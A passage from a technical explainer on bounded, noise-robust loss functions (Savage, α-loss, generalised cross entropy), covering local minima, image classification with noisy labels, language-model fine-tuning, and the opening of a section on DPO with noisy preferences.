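- the loss is zero when the output equals the target and positive otherwise;
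- the loss, as a function of the weighted sum, is continuous and bounded.

Squared error on a logistic output meets all three. So for any n and d, some data set of n examples with d features each gives a training loss with at least ⌊n/d⌋^d distinct local minima, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. This lower bound is 25 for ten examples with two features, and ten billion for 100 examples with ten features.

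The targets in this theorem are outputs that the neuron can produce, so for a logistic neuron they lie strictly between 0 and 1. Ordinary class labels correspond to targets of 0 and 1, but averaging over random flips gives intermediate targets. In the formula for the three-point data, the Savage loss averaged over the flips is squared error with a target of 0.9, plus a constant.

The proof places each example's minimum where the curves of the others are flat. Take one weight w and three examples at x = 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, all with a target of 0.9. On the Savage scale, each example's loss is lowest at a score of 1.1, which requires w = 1.1, 110 or 11,000. Increasing w beyond about 1.2 raises the loss on the example at x = 1 by more than it lowers the other two losses, so there is a local minimum there. Near w = 117, that example's curve is flat and the total loss mainly follows the curve of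 the example at x = 0.01, which gives another minimum. The last is near w = 11,000. Repeating the construction separately for each of d features multiplies the numbers of minima.

All three minima correctly classify every example as positive. A local minimum isn't necessarily a bad classifier, and the theorem's count of minima doesn't measure how many errors they make.

The construction also needs examples that no single set of weights can fit exactly. Auer and colleagues prove that if some weights give zero training loss, and the transfer function and loss are monotone (the loss never decreases as an error grows in the same direction), there are no local minima apart from the global one. Noise rules out zero loss on the three-point data, because no weights give all four examples a probability of exactly 0.9. Even with a constant term added to the neuron, there can still be ⌊n/2d⌋^d minima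 for symmetric losses and transfer functions, including squared error with the logistic function.

Auer and colleagues left open whether natural data produce exponentially many minima. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017) cites later work on single neurons in which a random starting point in high dimensions is overwhelmingly likely to lie in the basin of a bad local minimum. That result also concerns constructed data.

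#### Hardness and convergence

Yu and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find the global minimum for any bounded, non-constant loss in linear regression. A large number of local minima doesn't prove this by itself, because a clever algorithm might avoid them.

Problems with few weights can still be solved by grid search. The grid that van Rooyen and colleagues searched on the three-point data, from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.025 for each of two weights, has about 640,000 points. The same grid for ten weights would have about 10²⁹. Even when a problem is hard in the worst case, an ordinary local search may do well on typical data.

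Convergence theorems for non-convex losses usually don't guarantee that training finds a good classifier. *On the Convergence of A Family of Robust Losses for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Han, Tsang and Chen, 2016) shows that after T steps the training loss is within a constant times 1/T of its value at a local minimum. The proof assumes that the training loss is smooth and curves upwards everywhere in a ball around that minimum, and that the steps are small enough for the loss never to rise. The bad minimum at (1.2, 16) also has such a ball around it, so a result of this type would guarantee convergence to a classifier that misclassifies half of the data.

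Their experiments are more encouraging. They trained linear classifiers, starting from zero weights, on six data sets with flipped labels and up to four million examples. Their bounded losses were clearly more robust than the alternatives in most cases, and training converged quickly. So local search from zero can work well on real data, although no theorem establishes when it will.

### Why neural networks moved to cross-entropy

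The Savage loss is squared error applied to a logistic output, a combination neural-network researchers knew well. Auer and colleagues note that by the mid-1990s, researchers had often suggested replacing squared error with cross-entropy.

With squared error, the chain rule multiplies the error 1 − p by the slope of the logistic function, p(1 − p). When an output is very wrong, p is near zero, so this slope is also near zero and the weights hardly change, which is called saturation. Cross-entropy avoids this because the size of its gradient is 1 − p. At a margin of −5, this gradient is about 75 times as large as the one from squared error.

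Auer and colleagues generalise this to any increasing, differentiable transfer function g. If a is the weighted sum and y the target, their matching loss is

∫ (g(z) − y) dz, from z = g⁻¹(y) to z = a.

The derivative of the matching loss with respect to a is the output minus the target, with no extra factor that could vanish. This derivative never decreases as a grows, so the loss is convex in a, and hence in the weights. The matching loss is cross-entropy for the logistic function and squared error (up to a factor of ½) for the identity function.

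Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos went back to the older combination because of its flatness, which had previously been seen as a flaw. The Savage loss ignores bad mistakes, which helps when the labels are wrong. If the labels are clean, cross-entropy is the better choice because it keeps correcting those mistakes. Cross-entropy also removes the vanishing factor at the output of a network with several layers, although the training problem is still non-convex.

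### Starting from a convex solution

One remedy is to minimise a convex loss first and start from the result, as the concave-convex procedure does with its initial least-squares fit. By then, most clean examples should have reasonable margins, so only the outliers lie on the flat part of the non-convex loss.

On the three-point data, starting from the logistic solution works only by luck. With γ = 0.005, that solution is about (2.3, 38). The Savage loss doubles the score before converting it to a probability, so we should halve these weights to keep the same probabilities. Descent from the halved weights ends at the bad minimum. If we forget to halve them, w₁ starts beyond the point of greatest resistance and descent finds the perfect solution. With γ = 0.002, descent fails whether or not we halve the weights.

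In *t-logistic regression*, Ding and Vishwanathan (2010) report that their algorithm tolerates label noise and, unlike other algorithms with non-convex losses, is fairly robust to the choice of initial values. For the version of their loss that van Rooyen and colleagues tested, one reason may be that the pull fades slowly. At a margin of −5 it is still 0.18, compared with 0.0002 for the original Savage loss. But on the three-point data with 30 per cent noise, the best linear classifier under this loss is itself wrong, so no choice of starting point would help.

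#### A convex problem built from the bounded loss

Yu and colleagues build a convex starting problem from the bounded loss itself. They write the bounded loss as a minimum over a weight η between 0 and 1, much like the weights for truncated least squares:

ρ(r) = min over η of [ηℓ(r) + ψ(η)],

where ℓ is a convex loss and ψ charges for ignoring an example. Alternating between the weights and the regression coefficients can get stuck. To avoid this, they rewrite the problem in terms of the weights and a matrix that is fully determined by them. The only non-convex requirement is that this matrix have rank one. Dropping that requirement leaves a convex problem, which they solve in polynomial time. They keep the resulting weights, fit the coefficients to them, and then refine both by alternation.

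*Relaxed Clipping*, an earlier paper from the same group (Yu, Yang and colleagues), uses a related relaxation for losses capped at a maximum value.

Yu and colleagues took 108 training examples from each of four real data sets and corrupted 5 per cent of them by multiplying the features by 100 and the outputs by 10,000. The artificial data had 100 training examples, each with a 40 per cent chance of being an outlier. The table gives root-mean-square errors on clean test data.

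| Method | Artificial | Housing | Abalone | Pumadyn | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error (convex) | 4.89 | 1,303 | 7.30 | 1.29 | 6.54 |
| Bounded absolute error, alternation only | 0.73 | 1,005 | 7.30 | 1.29 | 1.61 |
| Bounded absolute error, relaxation first | 0.53 | 8 | 2.98 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Bounded squared error, alternation only | 0.52 | 967 | 8.39 | 0.81 | 7.74 |
| Bounded squared error, relaxation first | 0.52 | 9 | 7.60 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

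Most of the benefit of a bounded loss can be lost in training. On the housing data, capping absolute error reduces the test error by less than a quarter if training uses alternation alone, but by more than 99 per cent with the relaxation. On abalone and Pumadyn, alternation with absolute error brings no improvement over the convex loss.

The relaxation also gives a limit on how far the final training loss can be above the true minimum of the bounded problem. The relaxation's optimal value can't exceed that minimum, so the excess is at most the final loss minus the relaxation's optimal value. On average this difference was about 1 per cent or less of the final loss on three of the data sets, but 27 per cent for bounded absolute error on Pumadyn.

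The method isn't a complete solution. Yu and colleagues describe it as more computationally involved than standard approaches, and the training sets were tiny. A smooth bounded loss, r²/(1 + r²), had the lowest error on the abalone dataset, at 2.30. The guarantee against a single corrupted example holds only under certain conditions, such as when either the example's output or its features stay bounded.

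### Making the loss non-convex gradually

We can move from a convex loss to a bounded one in stages, lowering the loss's upper bound at each stage and starting from the previous solution. This is often called graduated non-convexity.

Starting with a large threshold and lowering it fixes the simplest failure of truncated least squares, in which the first estimate for the numbers 0, ±0.1, ±0.2 and 14 left all of them beyond the threshold τ = 2. With τ = 5, only the 14 is beyond the threshold. Dropping it moves the estimate to 0, and τ can then safely fall to 2 or 1. This works however far out the outlier is, provided that the first threshold lies between the good numbers' errors and the outlier's.

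Gradual truncation doesn't fix leverage, because it removes the examples that fit worst at each stage and helps only if the outliers are among them. In the spam example with a mislabelled message at 20 links, the first least-squares fit matches the bad message better than the three genuine spam messages, whose errors lie between 1.13 and 1.15. Lowering τ from 1.2 to 1.14 drops the genuine spam message with 6 links. The next fit has errors of about 1.3 on the other two, so truncation drops them too. Only messages labelled "ordinary" remain, so the filter lets everything through.

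### The α-loss

Sypherd, Stromberg and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothly Giving up*, use a family of losses in which one parameter, α, controls the degree of non-convexity:

φ(v) = (α/(α − 1))·(1 − p^(1 − 1/α)), with p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

The α-loss equals the exponential loss at α = ½ and, in the limits, the logistic loss at α = 1 and the sigmoid loss at α = ∞. It is convex up to α = 1. Above that, it is bounded by α/(α − 1), and the size of its gradient with respect to the margin is p^(1 − 1/α)(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. This gradient shrinks toward zero on badly misclassified examples, which Sypherd and colleagues call "giving up" on them.

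The next table compares members of the family with the Savage loss. The middle column gives the largest γ at which the training loss on the three-point data, with 10 per cent noise, has a minimum that misclassifies both penalizers. The last column gives the results of repeating the earlier test with one clean example, on the logistic scale.

| Loss | Bad minimum exists for γ below about | Steps from v = −10 to 0 |
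|---|---|---|
| Logistic (α = 1) | 0.06 | 11 |
| α = 2 | 0.004 | 300 |
| α = 3 | 0.0003 | 1,200 |
| Savage | 0.009 | 11,000 |
| Sigmoid (α = ∞) | none | 22,000 |

Within the family, a larger α removes bad minima from more of these data sets but makes unlearned examples slower to recover. The bad minimum exists only if the large-margin example pushes against more confident predictions. That push weakens as α grows and the loss approaches the symmetric sigmoid loss, for which label flips only rescale the clean loss. The Savage loss does worse than α = 2 and α = 3 in both columns, so its shape is a poor compromise on this problem.

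Sypherd and colleagues also prove that whenever γ is small enough for a convex member of the family to fail, the loss with any finite α above 1 has an optimum that classifies all the clean data correctly. At that optimum, w₂ = 0 and w₁ is of order (α/γ) log(1/ρ − 1). With a third of the labels flipped and γ = 1/20, their grid search found (w₁, w₂) = (0.79, 1.41) for the logistic loss, which misclassifies both penalizers, and (41.59, 0) for α = 3, which classifies all the clean data correctly.

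This optimum can be only a local minimum, with a loss far above the lowest possible. With α = 1.1, 40 per cent noise and γ = 0.001, the perfect solution has an average loss of about 1.59, mostly from flipped copies of the large-margin example, while setting all the weights to zero gives only 0.67. When α is just above 1, the loss has such a high ceiling that it barely protects against heavy noise.

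#### Boosting and logistic regression with the α-loss

The boosting algorithm AdaBoost.α weights each example by the slope of the α-loss. For every α, it computes each step size with AdaBoost's formula, ½ log((1 − err)/err), so unlike ArchBoost, it doesn't search for the step that lowers its own loss the most.

Sypherd and colleagues tested the α-loss on Long and Servedio's data, with 21 yes/no features and 10 per cent of the training labels flipped. With decision trees of depth one, more rounds of boosting didn't improve the convex versions' accuracy on clean test data. The non-convex versions, with α above 1, kept improving and gained about 25 per cent. Results varied more across the 80 runs at α = 8 and α = 20, which they attribute to the greater non-convexity.

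The advantage held for trees of depth one or two. With deeper trees, all the boosters tested did about equally well, including XGBoost, which is widely used and based on the logistic loss. This fits the argument in *What killed the Convex Booster ?* that a richer model can make up for a convex loss. On a breast cancer data set, some α above 1 beat AdaBoost at every non-zero noise level tested.

Sypherd and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on 864,154 survey examples to predict from eight features, such as age, fever and loss of smell, whether a person had tested positive for COVID-19. Users of such a model often want to interpret its weights, so they measured the distance between the weights learned from noisy labels and those logistic regression learned from the original labels. Values of α above 1 reduced this distance at both noise levels, but the results again became less consistent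 as α grew.

Choosing α takes some tuning, but the useful range is limited because the loss soon becomes almost indistinguishable from the sigmoid loss as α increases. For small image-recognition networks, Sypherd and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the range at about 0.8 to 8.

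## Bounded losses in neural networks and language-model fine-tuning

Image-recognition researchers have used the α-loss since 2018 under the name generalised cross entropy. With many classes, an untrained network gives every label a low probability, so all the examples, including the clean ones, start on the flat part of a bounded loss. This problem doesn't show up in two-class data. A pretrained language model starts with high probabilities on familiar material and low ones on unfamiliar material, so bounded losses help with familiar material but fail on unfamiliar material.

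### From two classes to many

A network for K classes computes a score z_k for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_k = e^(z_k)/Σ e^(z_j). The cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the labelled class, and it has no upper bound.

Mean absolute error sums the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and a target of 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. If the labelled class has predicted probability p, it contributes 1 − p and the other classes together contribute another 1 − p, so the total is 2(1 − p), which never exceeds 2. With two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss and mean absolute error is twice the sigmoid loss.

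Squared error between the same two lists is Σp_k² + 1 − 2p. With two classes this equals 2(1 − p)², twice the Savage loss. A network trained to minimise squared error on softmax outputs therefore uses a multiclass version of the Savage loss.

*Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) extended the symmetry condition to K classes. A loss is symmetric if its values for the K possible labels add up to the same constant whatever the network predicts. Mean absolute error meets the condition because its value for label k is 2(1 − p_k), where p_k is the predicted probability of class k, and these values sum to 2K − 2. Cross-entropy doesn't meet it, and neither does squared error, whose sum varies between K − 1 and 2K − 2.

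The proof that symmetry protects against random errors works as it does for two classes. Under symmetric noise at rate ρ, an example with loss L under its correct label has an expected loss of

(1 − ρ)L + (ρ/(K − 1))(C − L) = (1 − ρK/(K − 1))L + a constant.

The factor in front of L is positive as long as ρ is below (K − 1)/K, so noisy and clean labels give the same best classifier. With ten classes, the theorem holds for any noise rate below 90 per cent, because the correct class is then still the most common label. For class-dependent noise, the theorem also requires that some classifier reach zero expected loss on clean data and that each wrong label be rarer than the right one.

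Ghosh and colleagues then trained networks on six data sets with noisy labels. The table shows test accuracy on clean labels, in per cent, for five of them.

| Data set | Classes | Wrong labels | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 60% | 58.9 | 97.7 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10 | 60% | 30.8 | 52.6 | 53.3 |
| RCV1 (news) | 50 | 60% | 79.1 | 86.8 | 86.4 |
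| Reuters newswire | 46 | 60% | 46.7 | 40.8 | 63.6 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 2 | 30% | 64.7 | 65.1 | 73.5 |

Squared error matches mean absolute error on the images and RCV1, but on IMDb, where it is exactly the Savage loss, it does no better than cross-entropy. These results are more uneven than Ghosh and colleagues suggest when they place squared error between the other two losses.

A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the network gives a mislabelled review's wrong label a probability of 0.1. It would then give the correct label on an identical review a probability of 0.9. Under cross-entropy, the wrong label pulls on the score with strength 0.9 and the correct one with strength 0.1. Under squared error, the pulls are 0.32 and 0.036. The ratio is nine to one in both cases because both losses are strictly proper, so their pulls balance when the predicted probabilities match the true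 label frequencies. Mean absolute error gives the two reviews equal pulls, so the prediction moves toward whichever label is more common. The Savage loss weakens the pull of a bad label and the pull of the good labels opposing it by the same factor.

### Why mean absolute error underfits

Ghosh and colleagues warned that training with mean absolute error would be slow because its gradient can quickly saturate. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) gives an example from an image network trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 with clean labels. With mean absolute error, the network's best test accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data was 38.29 per cent. With cross-entropy, it reached 39.92 per cent after seven passes.

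For the loss 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the labelled class, the gradient with respect to that class's score has size p(1 − p). An untrained network with a hundred classes starts with p near 0.01, so the gradient is about 0.01. When p reaches 0.5 on an example, the gradient is 0.25, or 25 times as large. The examples on which the network happens to do well first therefore dominate the total gradient, and the network learns the rest later. With ten classes, the ratio is less than three.

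Lemire Paquin and colleagues describe this starting point in another way. They derive a many-class unhinged loss,

−z_y + (1/K) Σ z_k,

where z_y is the score of the labelled class. Under mild conditions, such as treating all classes alike, it is the only convex symmetric loss. When all the scores are equal, 1 − p has the same gradient as this loss divided by K. Training with mean absolute error therefore begins like unhinged training, but K times more slowly. (Zhang and Sabuncu, among others, call mean absolute error itself the unhinged loss. But it is linear in the probability, whereas the loss above is linear in the scores.) Lemire Paquin and colleagues propose a mixture of the two that stays symmetric, with one parameter that controls how far the loss flattens.

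### Generalised cross entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu's remedy gives up some symmetry in exchange for easier training. Generalised cross entropy is

(1 − p^q)/q, with q above 0 and at most 1.

The generalized cross-entropy loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the model assigns to the given label. It approaches −log p as q approaches 0 and equals 1 − p at q = 1. Setting q = 1 − 1/α gives the α-loss, so the recommended value of q = 0.7 corresponds to an α of about 3.3. The loss never exceeds 1/q, and its gradient with respect to the given label's logit has magnitude p^q(1 − p).

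In the example of the two reviews, a mislabelled copy at p = 0.1 produces a gradient 9^(1 − q) times as large as the correctly labelled copy does. This ratio is 9 for cross-entropy (the limit q → 0), about 1.9 for q = 0.7 and 1 for mean absolute error (q = 1).

The bound on the damage from random flips also carries over from two classes. Training on noisy labels raises the clean loss by at most

ρ(K^(1 − q) − 1)/(q(K − 1 − ρK)).

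With q = 0.7 and 40 per cent noise, this bound is 0.11 for ten classes and 0.03 for a hundred. The bound tightens as the number of classes grows, but it does not reflect that training also gets harder, because it assumes that training finds the global minimum.

Zhang and Sabuncu also truncate the loss, making it constant wherever p falls below a threshold of 0.5. Nearly every example is below the threshold at the start of training, so they first train on all the data, for 40 passes on CIFAR-10 and 80 on CIFAR-100. They then drop the examples below the threshold and update the selection every ten passes. Truncated least squares alternates between fitting and selecting in the same way.

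The table gives their test accuracies, in per cent, with 40 per cent noise. The last row shows a corrected cross-entropy that uses the true error rates between classes, which are rarely available in practice.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, symmetric | CIFAR-10, class-dependent | CIFAR-100, symmetric | CIFAR-100, class-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.9 | 80.1 | 48.2 | 42.7 |
| Mean absolute error | 67.0 | 45.5 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
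| Generalised, q = 0.7 | 87.1 | 76.7 | 61.8 | 47.2 |
| Generalised, cut off | 87.6 | 82.3 | 62.6 | 47.7 |
| Cross-entropy, error rates known | 85.1 | 88.1 | 54.7 | 70.8 |

The new loss clearly beats cross-entropy when the label errors are symmetric. When the errors depend on the class, it gains little on CIFAR-100 and, without the cut-off, does worse than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that networks become too confident in wrong labels when the noise swaps similar classes, such as trucks and automobiles.

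To estimate the size of this effect, suppose the network's predictions for pictures of trucks depend only on how often each label occurs among them. The probabilities that minimise generalised cross entropy are then proportional to the label frequencies raised to the power 1/(1 − q). With q = 0.7, if 40 per cent of the trucks are labelled "automobile", the network gives that label a probability of 0.21, and a mislabelled truck has a pull of 0.26. If the same 40 per cent is spread evenly over nine wrong classes, each wrong label gets a probability of about 0.0002 and a pull of about 0.002. A bounded loss therefore greatly reduces the pull of a wrong label only when the network gives that label a low probability, and systematic errors raise that probability.

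### A thousand classes

A compromise that works for a hundred classes can fail with a thousand. In *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2023) found that the scores of newly initialised networks roughly follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, however many classes there are. With K classes, the labelled class's average probability is therefore 1/K. The table gives the pull at that probability and the margin at which a two-class example would have the same probability.

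| Classes | Starting p | Two-class margin | Cross-entropy | Generalised, q = 0.7 | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | −2.2 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | −6.9 | 1.00 | 0.008 | 0.001 |

When a model scores a thousand classes equally, it gives every example's label a probability of 0.001, about as low as the label of a blatant outlier gets in a two-class problem. Squared error doesn't help, because at equal scores it has the same gradient as mean absolute error.

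Staats and colleagues tested this on WebVision, a collection of more than a million web images in 1,000 classes. Training with cross-entropy gave 62.6 per cent accuracy on the validation images. Generalised cross entropy gave 13.3 per cent, and two other losses that had been robust to noise on smaller problems gave 7.5 and 1.0 per cent.

Their first remedy is to recalculate q so that the starting gradient stays the same when the number of classes changes. A class with a score of zero has a probability of about 0.006 among 100 classes and 0.0006 among 1,000. Lowering q from 0.7 to 0.48 keeps p^q at about 0.03. With q set this way, generalised cross entropy reached 64.9 per cent on WebVision, slightly better than cross-entropy.

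In the second remedy, Staats and colleagues keep the loss but add a constant to the labelled class's score during training. This raises that class's average starting probability to 0.15. The constant is 0.5 for ten classes, 3.0 for a hundred and 5.2 for a thousand. On clean CIFAR-100, the change raised the accuracy of networks trained with mean absolute error from 6.8 to 76.5 per cent, compared with 75.9 for cross-entropy.

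The shift also made the loss sensitive to noise again. With 40 per cent label noise on CIFAR-100, the shifted loss reached 44.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 46.5 for cross-entropy and 61.2 for generalised cross entropy. Halving the shift to 1.5 raised accuracy under this noise to 55.7 per cent but lowered accuracy on clean data by 1.7 points. Staats and colleagues acknowledge that their formula tends to make the shift too large.

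### Noisy image labels in 2026

More recent losses have improved on these results, especially for less artificial noise. In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, Hu and Ma (2026) compared their losses with more than a dozen others under four kinds of label error. The table gives test accuracies in per cent for cross-entropy, generalised cross entropy and one of the new losses, BQF. The noise rate is 40 per cent except in the last column, where the errors come from human annotators. For CIFAR-10, that column uses the worst set of human labels.

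| Data and loss | Clean | Symmetric | Class-dependent | Instance-dependent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 90.4 | 58.1 | 73.6 | 57.9 | 61.8 |
| CIFAR-10, generalised | 89.3 | 82.3 | 72.8 | 79.9 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10, BQF | 91.6 | 87.6 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 81.8 |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 71.4 | 40.0 | 41.8 | 41.9 | 49.7 |
| CIFAR-100, generalised | 64.6 | 57.5 | 41.9 | 58.0 | 51.6 |
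| CIFAR-100, BQF | 71.5 | 64.6 | 60.3 | 64.1 | 59.8 |

Bounding the loss again does not help generalised cross entropy when label errors depend on the class. On human labels for CIFAR-100, it scores only two points higher than cross-entropy, and on clean data it scores seven points lower. BQF matches cross-entropy on clean data and beats it by at least seven points in every noisy-label setting.

The differences between losses are smaller on large collections with natural errors. Hu and Ma trained on 50 of WebVision's classes and measured 65.5 per cent for cross-entropy, 69.9 for generalised cross entropy and 72.2 for their loss BEF, a close relative of BQF. Generalised cross entropy beat cross-entropy here, although with its usual settings it barely learned when trained on all 1,000 classes. On Clothing1M, a million clothing photographs in 14 categories, the three losses scored 68.0, 69.1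 and 70.0 per cent.

#### Learning wrong labels late in training

Bounded losses delay the learning of wrong labels but may not prevent it. Hu and Ma tracked the test accuracy of generalised cross entropy and another robust loss on CIFAR-100 under five kinds of noise. Accuracy rose quickly at first, but under several kinds of noise it later levelled off or fell. They take this as a sign that the network was gradually fitting the wrong labels.

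The shape of the loss allows this. With q = 0.7, a wrong label at p = 0.01 has a small but nonzero pull of 0.04. If training slowly raises p, the pull grows and raises p faster, up to a maximum pull of 0.32 at p = 0.41.

With one label per image, a flexible network can bring even mean absolute error close to zero by reproducing the wrong labels. The symmetry theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the average over many random flips. In practice, the network is protected because it learns the wrong labels more slowly, so it matters a great deal when training stops.

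The accuracies in Zhang and Sabuncu's table above come from the point in training with the best validation accuracy. In a separate test, they reported accuracy after 100 passes through the training data, using a small network without data augmentation (random changes to the images that make them harder to memorise). With 40 per cent symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, generalised cross entropy scored 64.8 per cent, only slightly above cross-entropy's 62.4. Mean absolute error scored 74.3, and the cut-off version of generalised cross entropy scored 79.1. The cut-off version holds up better because the examples it drops have no effect on the updates to the network's weights.

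Hu and Ma designed their losses to stop late memorisation by using the other classes' probabilities. They suspect that when a network memorises a wrong label, it also tends to raise the probabilities of unrelated classes. One of the loss's two parts compares the labelled class with each other class i through the ratio p/(p + p_i), where p and p_i are the two classes' predicted probabilities. If p is small, even a slight rise in p_i lowers this ratio noticeably, so the loss discourages changes that raise both. Each part alone did worse than a balanced combination on the human-labelled data.

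### Fine-tuning a language model

A language model is also a classifier, because at each step it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on example answers, normally by minimising −log p at every token, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token. An untrained model would start with p near 0.00001, where the loss 1 − p is practically flat. But pretraining has already taught the model to predict many of these tokens.

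*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured the average probability that models assigned to the tokens in the training data before fine-tuning. For worked solutions to math problems, it was 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.76 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. It was about 0.5 for medical reasoning and about 0.01 for figfont puzzles, which involve words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters.

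They then fine-tuned models with the losses

(1 − p^α)/α, which have the gradient weight p^α(1 − p).

This is generalised cross entropy with α in place of q, but α can exceed 1. This α is different from the one in the α-loss. The weight measures how strongly training raises the correct token's score, and it is largest when the token's probability p is α/(1 + α). Cross-entropy, the limit as α approaches 0, puts the most weight on the least likely tokens. Li and colleagues write the α = 1 loss as −p, leaving out the constant because it doesn't affect training. Its weight peaks at p = 0.5. With α = 10, the peak is at 0.91, so training mostly strengthens predictions that already have high probability.

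The table gives average percentage accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The fourth column shows the accuracy for cross-entropy when tokens with probability below 0.2 are excluded.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | −log p | −log p, only p ≥ 0.2 | −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 6.49 | 10.33 | 10.56 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.49 | 11.10 | 18.65 | 19.11 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.97 | 17.00 | 32.04 | 32.75 |
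| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23 | 22.67 | 38.16 | 36.51 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, standard fine-tuning added 2.4 points and lowered the score on two of the five benchmarks. Both alternatives added at least 16 points. The gradient in the fourth column is that of cross-entropy capped at −log 0.2, or 1.61, which is another truncated loss. It does about as well as −p, which suggests that most of the gain comes from ignoring unlikely tokens and the exact shape of the loss matters less.

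Further tests on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B support this. The least likely 10 per cent of tokens accounted for most of the damage from cross-entropy. Training on only the most likely 10 per cent gave better results than standard fine-tuning on all tokens, with each of three losses.

On the puzzles, the order reverses. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.20 per cent of them after training with −log p and none after training with −p. Training with −p also made its answers less similar to the correct text than they were before fine-tuning. On a similarity scale of 0 to 100, the model scored 44.92 before fine-tuning, 82.48 after training with −log p and 10.15 after training with −p. None of the other three models solved more than 1.34 per cent with either loss, so the evidence for successful learning comes mainly from one model.

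The two losses performed similarly on medical questions, where the starting probabilities were intermediate. LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 47.23 per cent with −log p and 45.89 per cent with −p, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 33.56 per cent with −log p and 33.83 per cent with −p.

These results fit Staats and colleagues' explanation for image networks. At p = 0.01, a token's gradient under −p is about a hundredth of its gradient under −log p. A dataset full of such tokens therefore has little effect on the model, and that effect comes from the few tokens the model already predicts well. In a sweep over α, accuracy on the puzzles was highest at 0.1, the smallest value tested, and fell quickly as α rose towards 1. Accuracy on mathematics rose until α reached about 1 and then stayed level.

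Which loss does better depends on the model's size as well as the subject. When Qwen2.5 models were tuned on the same general instruction data, −log p did better at 3 billion parameters and −p at 14 billion. Li and colleagues also found that −p did better on programming, and −log p on instructions in languages with little training data. They prove a version of the reversal between weak and strong models, but the theorem compares only how fast the two losses reduce the error at the first instant of training, and it assumes that the weak model's predictions are uniform over the vocabulary.

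### What a low probability can mean

A token to which the model assigns a probability p of 0.01 may be an error in the training data or a fact that the training is supposed to teach. The loss depends only on p, so it treats both cases the same way whatever the value of α. Changing the loss therefore means guessing which case is more common in the dataset. In mathematics, the better guess is that such tokens are errors, while in unfamiliar puzzles they are more likely to be what the model needs to learn.

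Third, the token may be one of several correct choices. A worked solution may continue with "hence" where the model would have written "so". Li and colleagues describe the unlikely tokens in mathematics as noise, but their accuracy figures don't show how many were wrong and how many were just worded differently. Forcing the model to copy either kind teaches it nothing useful about mathematics.

The average starting probability takes little compute to measure and can help in choosing a loss before training. But the average doesn't show why some examples have low probability. A medical dataset may contain both typing errors and new drug names, and a bounded loss would ignore both, even though the model needs to learn the drug names. Li and colleagues also caution that probability isn't the same as ability, because models can be confidently wrong. A bounded loss performs worst in that case because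 it ignores the examples that would correct the model.

*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes how such losses affect the rest of the probabilities. When a model minimises cross-entropy towards a target distribution Q, the slope of the loss with respect to the score of token k is p_k − Q_k, where p_k is the model's probability for that token. Given the slopes g_k of any loss, one can therefore calculate the target that would have produced them, Q_k = p_k − g_k.

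Ordinary fine-tuning has a target of 1 for the observed token and 0 for all the others. For the loss −p, the implied target is

Q = p × (the observed token) + (1 − p) × (the model's current predictions).

The observed token's target is therefore p + (1 − p)p, or 1 − (1 − p)². At p = 0.8 this is 0.96, close to full imitation. At p = 0.01 it is about 0.02, so the model hardly has to change, and the remaining 98 per cent of the probability stays where the model had already put it. Weighting the tokens by some other measure has the same limitation. It controls how strongly the model imitates the token but doesn't determine what the model should predict instead.

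Xie and colleagues replace the second part of the target with a blend of the model's predictions and those of a teacher, another language model. If the blend comes entirely from the teacher, a token at p = 0.01 gets a target of about 0.60 when the teacher gives it a probability of 0.6, and about 0.01 when the teacher gives it 0.001. The teacher's predictions can therefore distinguish knowledge the model lacks from a likely error, which p alone can't do. They report better results than existing methods in all ten combinations of dataset and model they tested. The method needs a teacher that is accurate on the subject, and there may not be one for a really new topic.

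### Noisy human preferences

Developers also train language models on comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to a prompt and marks the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model π on these pairs without a separate model of the annotator's preferences. It compares π with a fixed reference model π_ref through the score

g = β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)),

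where β is a positive constant, and minimises log(1 + e^(−g)). This is the logistic loss with g as the margin, so the two-class theory applies, with an annotator's mistake in place of a flipped label.

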